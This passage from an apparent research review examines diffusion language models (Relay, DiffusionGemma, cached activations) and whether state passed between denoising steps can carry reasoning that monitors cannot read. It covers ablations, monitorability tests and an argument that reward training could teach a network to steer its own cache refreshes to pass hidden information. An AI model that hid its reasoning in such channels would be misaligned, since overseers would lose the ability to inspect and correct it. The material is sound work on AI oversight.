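4. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors of both passes.

Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the errors of the two passes, $h_1$ the vector passed between them, and $\ell_2$ the scores that the second pass gives to the tokens. The adjustment to the weights $\theta$ then follows

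$$\nabla_\theta (L_1 + L_2) = \text{direct terms} + \left(\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top} \left(\frac{\partial \ell_2}{\partial h_1}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\ell_2} L_2$$

The direct terms improve each pass given the input it received. The last term trains the first pass to compute a vector that helps the second pass predict better. A stop-gradient removes this term, and caches added after training have no equivalent.

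Rozonover and colleagues measured the effect of each component on hard Sudoku puzzles, using small networks of about 7 million parameters. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Training | Puzzles solved (%) | Passes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard masked diffusion | 20.3 | 13.8 |
| Two steps in the network's own filling order, no carried vector | 38.7 | 12.5 |
| The same with a carried vector and a stop-gradient | 58.4 | 7.6 |
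| Relay | 62.7 | 7.4 |

Learning to read the vector added about 20 percentage points, and learning to write it added 4 more. In a variant with separate weights for turning tokens into vectors and vectors into tokens, learning to write added 2.6 points. That is no more than the variation between training runs, so the benefit of learning to write is much less certain than that of learning to read.

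In these networks, a vector computed for one step's prediction already contained much that was useful to the next step, before any training signal had shaped it for that purpose. The stale vectors that approximate caches reuse in LLaDA may likewise contain useful results that the network has never learned to use. Performance also depends on how the vector is fed back. Rozonover and colleagues tried a mechanism closer to a cache, in which the new step's tokens attend to the previous step's last-layer vectors. It solved 46.9% of the puzzles in a single run, compared with 65.1% for simple addition.

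The pattern is weaker in a language model. Rozonover and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Fast-dLLM v2 for 200 more steps and tested it on programming problems.

| Further training | HumanEval (%) | Passes | MBPP (%) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.4 | 130.7 | 43.9 | 84.8 |
| Two steps, no carried vector | 42.7 | 118.4 | 46.6 | 76.6 |
| Carried vector with a stop-gradient | 38.4 | 104.4 | 43.1 | 80.1 |
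| Relay | 42.1 | 88.3 | 46.6 | 78.8 |

Relay used a quarter fewer passes on HumanEval than a model trained the same way without a carried vector. It used no fewer on MBPP, and it did not raise accuracy on either test. With a stop-gradient, scores were lower with the carried vector than without it. Training lasted only 200 steps, which may be too short to show what a carried vector can do, but these results don't suggest that much of the language model's reasoning took place in it.

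Relay also shows how a carried vector could make an exact cache inexact. In Fast-dLLM v2, Relay operates only inside the current block, and finished blocks stay frozen. To keep the cache exact, the pass that stores a finished block must receive only tokens, so that the carried information ends with the block. If that pass also receives the carried vectors, the stored keys and values will depend on more than the text, and later blocks can use them until the end of the answer.

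Sheffield and colleagues think training through a passed state is especially likely to make the state hard to monitor. Such training makes many small changes to the state, each because it helps the next computation, and nothing ties the result to meanings that people know. Relay is trained this way. They consider reinforcement learning on written tokens less risky because it mostly searches among outputs that the pre-trained model could already produce. Loopholing's vector also counts as opaque under their rules because it isn't text, but its training puts less pressure on the vector's content.

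### DiffusionGemma and its readable vectors

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, from June 2026, passes vectors between steps at a much larger scale. It adapts a left-to-right model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens instead of masks, and any token can change until the canvas is finished.

The program runs the prompt through the network once and keeps the prompt's keys and values for all denoising steps. The prompt doesn't attend to the canvas, so the stored keys and values are exact. When a canvas is finished, the program adds its tokens to the prompt and starts a new canvas.

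Between steps, DiffusionGemma uses self-conditioning, which feeds its previous prediction back in as an extra input. For each position $i$, it computes

$$S_i^t = \sum_w p_i^t(w)\, E(w)$$

where $p_i^t(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ after step $t$ and $E(w)$ is the vector that stands for it. If the network gives "72" a probability of 60% and "68" one of 40%, it passes on $0.6\,E(72) + 0.4\,E(68)$. The next step sends this vector through a small feed-forward network and adds it to the vector of the token on the canvas. As in Loopholing, the result of the last layer returns to the first.

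Engels and colleagues calculated how this affects opaque serial depth. For a context of 256,000 tokens and 48 steps, their upper bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the 21,235 of the matching Gemma 4 model. If the tokens and vectors between steps count as readable, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The higher bound is close to the 606,000 for a LLaDA-sized model with Loopholing only by coincidence, since the models, numbers of steps and rules for gates differ. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which cuts the higher bound to about a third.

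The answer depends almost entirely on whether people can read the passed vectors. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position, spread the remaining probability evenly over all other tokens, and computed the vectors from the resulting distribution. Performance held up when they kept only eight tokens per position, and also when they kept only tokens with a probability above 0.03, of which there can be at most 33.

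The remaining tokens could still form a code, so Engels and colleagues ran the model on 800 user prompts from real conversations in WildChat and compared the tokens kept by each cutoff with the finished text. They counted a token as explained if it, or a similar token, appeared in the final text at the same position or up to ten positions away. With the threshold of 0.03, more than 85% of the tokens were explained even in the first steps. With a fixed eight tokens, many were unexplained, mainly in late steps, when one token has nearly all the probability and the other seven are close to noise. Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out that this noise carries reasoning.

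The similarity criterion is loose. A token counts as similar if it is among the 50 nearest neighbours of a final token in the vector space of a different model, Gemma 4 31B. With 21 positions to compare, up to 1,071 different tokens could match, and common words would often match by chance. A comparison with randomly drawn words of similar frequency would show how much of the 85% exceeds chance.

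Engels and colleagues also ran monitorability tests, in which a second system reads a model's response and tries to infer how the model arrived at it, for example whether a change to the prompt affected its reasoning. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well. However, this result is little evidence of what happens within a canvas, where the vectors pass, because the responses ran over many canvases and DiffusionGemma works much like a left-to-right model from one canvas to the next. On the one available test for misbehaviour, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so the monitor had nothing to detect.

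A single canvas can contain reasoning that disappears from the finished text. Engels and colleagues asked a model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, writing "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units place. In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 is missing from the final text but can be found in the predictions saved from each step.

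DiffusionGemma revises accepted tokens more often at faster settings. Pynadath, Perez-Nieves and colleagues (2026), in *RES*, found that 97% to 99% of accepted tokens never changed at the default setting, but revisions became frequent when they let the model accept less certain tokens to save time. At the loosest setting, the average score on three coding and science tests stayed near 70% when the model could revise accepted tokens, but fell to about 20% when it could not. The model's answers therefore depend more on tokens that are later replaced when it runs faster. Because accepted tokens can change, the limit on extra information from the order of commitment does not apply to DiffusionGemma.

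Engels and colleagues caution that DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from those of real tokens, which pushes them towards readable content, and that a different design or a large amount of reinforcement learning could make them much more opaque. Using the intermediate predictions for monitoring would also take a lot of compute, because the monitor would have to read predictions from every step. Sheffield and colleagues go further and doubt that techniques for interpreting vectors can replace readable text. They expect these techniques to work less well as models grow. The ablation is good evidence about DiffusionGemma, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about larger models.

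### The same tests on an approximate cache

Some of these tests would carry over to LLaDA or Dream with a cache, and the obstacles are different for each.

| Test | Could a researcher run it on an approximate cache? |
|---|---|
| Opaque serial depth | Yes. Stored vectors add nothing to the depth of one pass, but refresh decisions may. |
| Keeping only the most likely tokens in each passed vector | No, because keys and values have no list of token probabilities behind them. |
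| Comparing the passed tokens with the finished text | Only for predictions, not for keys and values. |
| Monitorability | Yes, without changes. |

The ablation works on DiffusionGemma because the model computes each vector from probabilities, which a researcher can edit. A key from layer 20 of LLaDA instead comes from a vector in the middle of the network. The logit lens tries to read such vectors by applying the network's final conversion into token scores to them. Engels and colleagues struggled to make it work on DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers, and there is no reason to expect LLaDA's keys and values to be easier to read.

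dLLM-Cache is a partial exception, because the layer outputs that it stores add up, together with the vector for the token or mask, to the final vector at a position. A researcher could take that sum from the store and convert it into probabilities, which would give the old prediction in readable form. She could then check whether it resembled the finished text, as in the WildChat analysis. The keys and values that other positions attend to would remain unread.

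The effect of stored state is easier to isolate with an approximate cache than in DiffusionGemma. A researcher can replace every cached vector with a fresh one and run the model exactly as in training. DiffusionGemma was trained with the self-conditioning vector as an input, so if removing it lowers the model's score, the unfamiliar input alone could be the cause.

Comparing LLaDA with and without a cache would also give a cleaner test of monitorability, because both versions share the same weights. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 have different weights, so a difference between them could come from their training. However, the tests need a model that writes out its reasoning and responds to changes in the prompt. Engels and colleagues had to drop several datasets because one of their models responded too little to such changes, and an older model with 8 billion parameters might fail on more of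 them.

### Rewards for answers generated with a cache

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the choices behind good answers more likely. This requires many answers, so developers have a reason to generate them with a cache. The program would then score answers that the model produced with stale activations, and training could reward the model for using those activations. Loopholing and Relay don't test this case, because both learned from given texts instead of a score. The argument below is therefore based on how training works rather than on experimental results.

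In its simplest form, the update after an answer with score $R$ is proportional to

$$R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\left(a_t \mid x_t, C_t\right)$$

where $a_t$ stands for the tokens committed in step $t$, $x_t$ for the text at the start of that step, $C_t$ for the stored activations, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the network gives to those tokens. The pressure to use the store depends on how the trainer treats $C_t$:

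- If the trainer computes the probabilities in a fresh pass and leaves out $C_t$, the update changes what the network predicts from the text alone. The cache influences which answers get a high score, but nothing directly teaches the network to read old vectors.
- If the trainer puts the stored vectors back in as fixed inputs, the network can learn to read them, as in Loopholing.
- If the trainer also sends the error back through the earlier passes that computed the stored vectors, the network can learn to write them for later use, as in Relay.

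In the Sudoku experiments, most of the gain came from reading the store, so treating it as a fixed input may be enough to make a model depend on it.

Training changes the weights, but not which text a stored vector came from or the layer at which the program reuses it. With Fast-dLLM's usual refresh at block boundaries, anyone could still rebuild the store from the current text, however long the model trains, and no chain of calculation could become longer than one pass. With dKV-Cache-Decode on GSM8K, the store could still hold at most about 34 bits of information beyond the current text. LLaDA may use none of those bits today, but training with reward could teach it to use more.

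The refresh decisions in EntropyCache, d²Cache and TraceQuery are a greater concern, because reinforcement learning on answers generated with caching could teach the network to use these decisions to pass information between steps. In EntropyCache, an uncertain prediction triggers a full pass, so training could teach the network to be uncertain wherever a full pass led to better answers. This would be harmless in itself, but the network would have learned to control its own refreshes, and in d²Cache the same kind of control could pass on far more information.

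Sheffield and colleagues expect large amounts of reinforcement learning to also make the half-filled texts of diffusion models harder to follow, even if only tokens pass between steps. A developer can at least avoid adding training pressure on the cache by generating the training answers with a block diffusion model that caches only finished blocks and recomputes the current block in full at every step.
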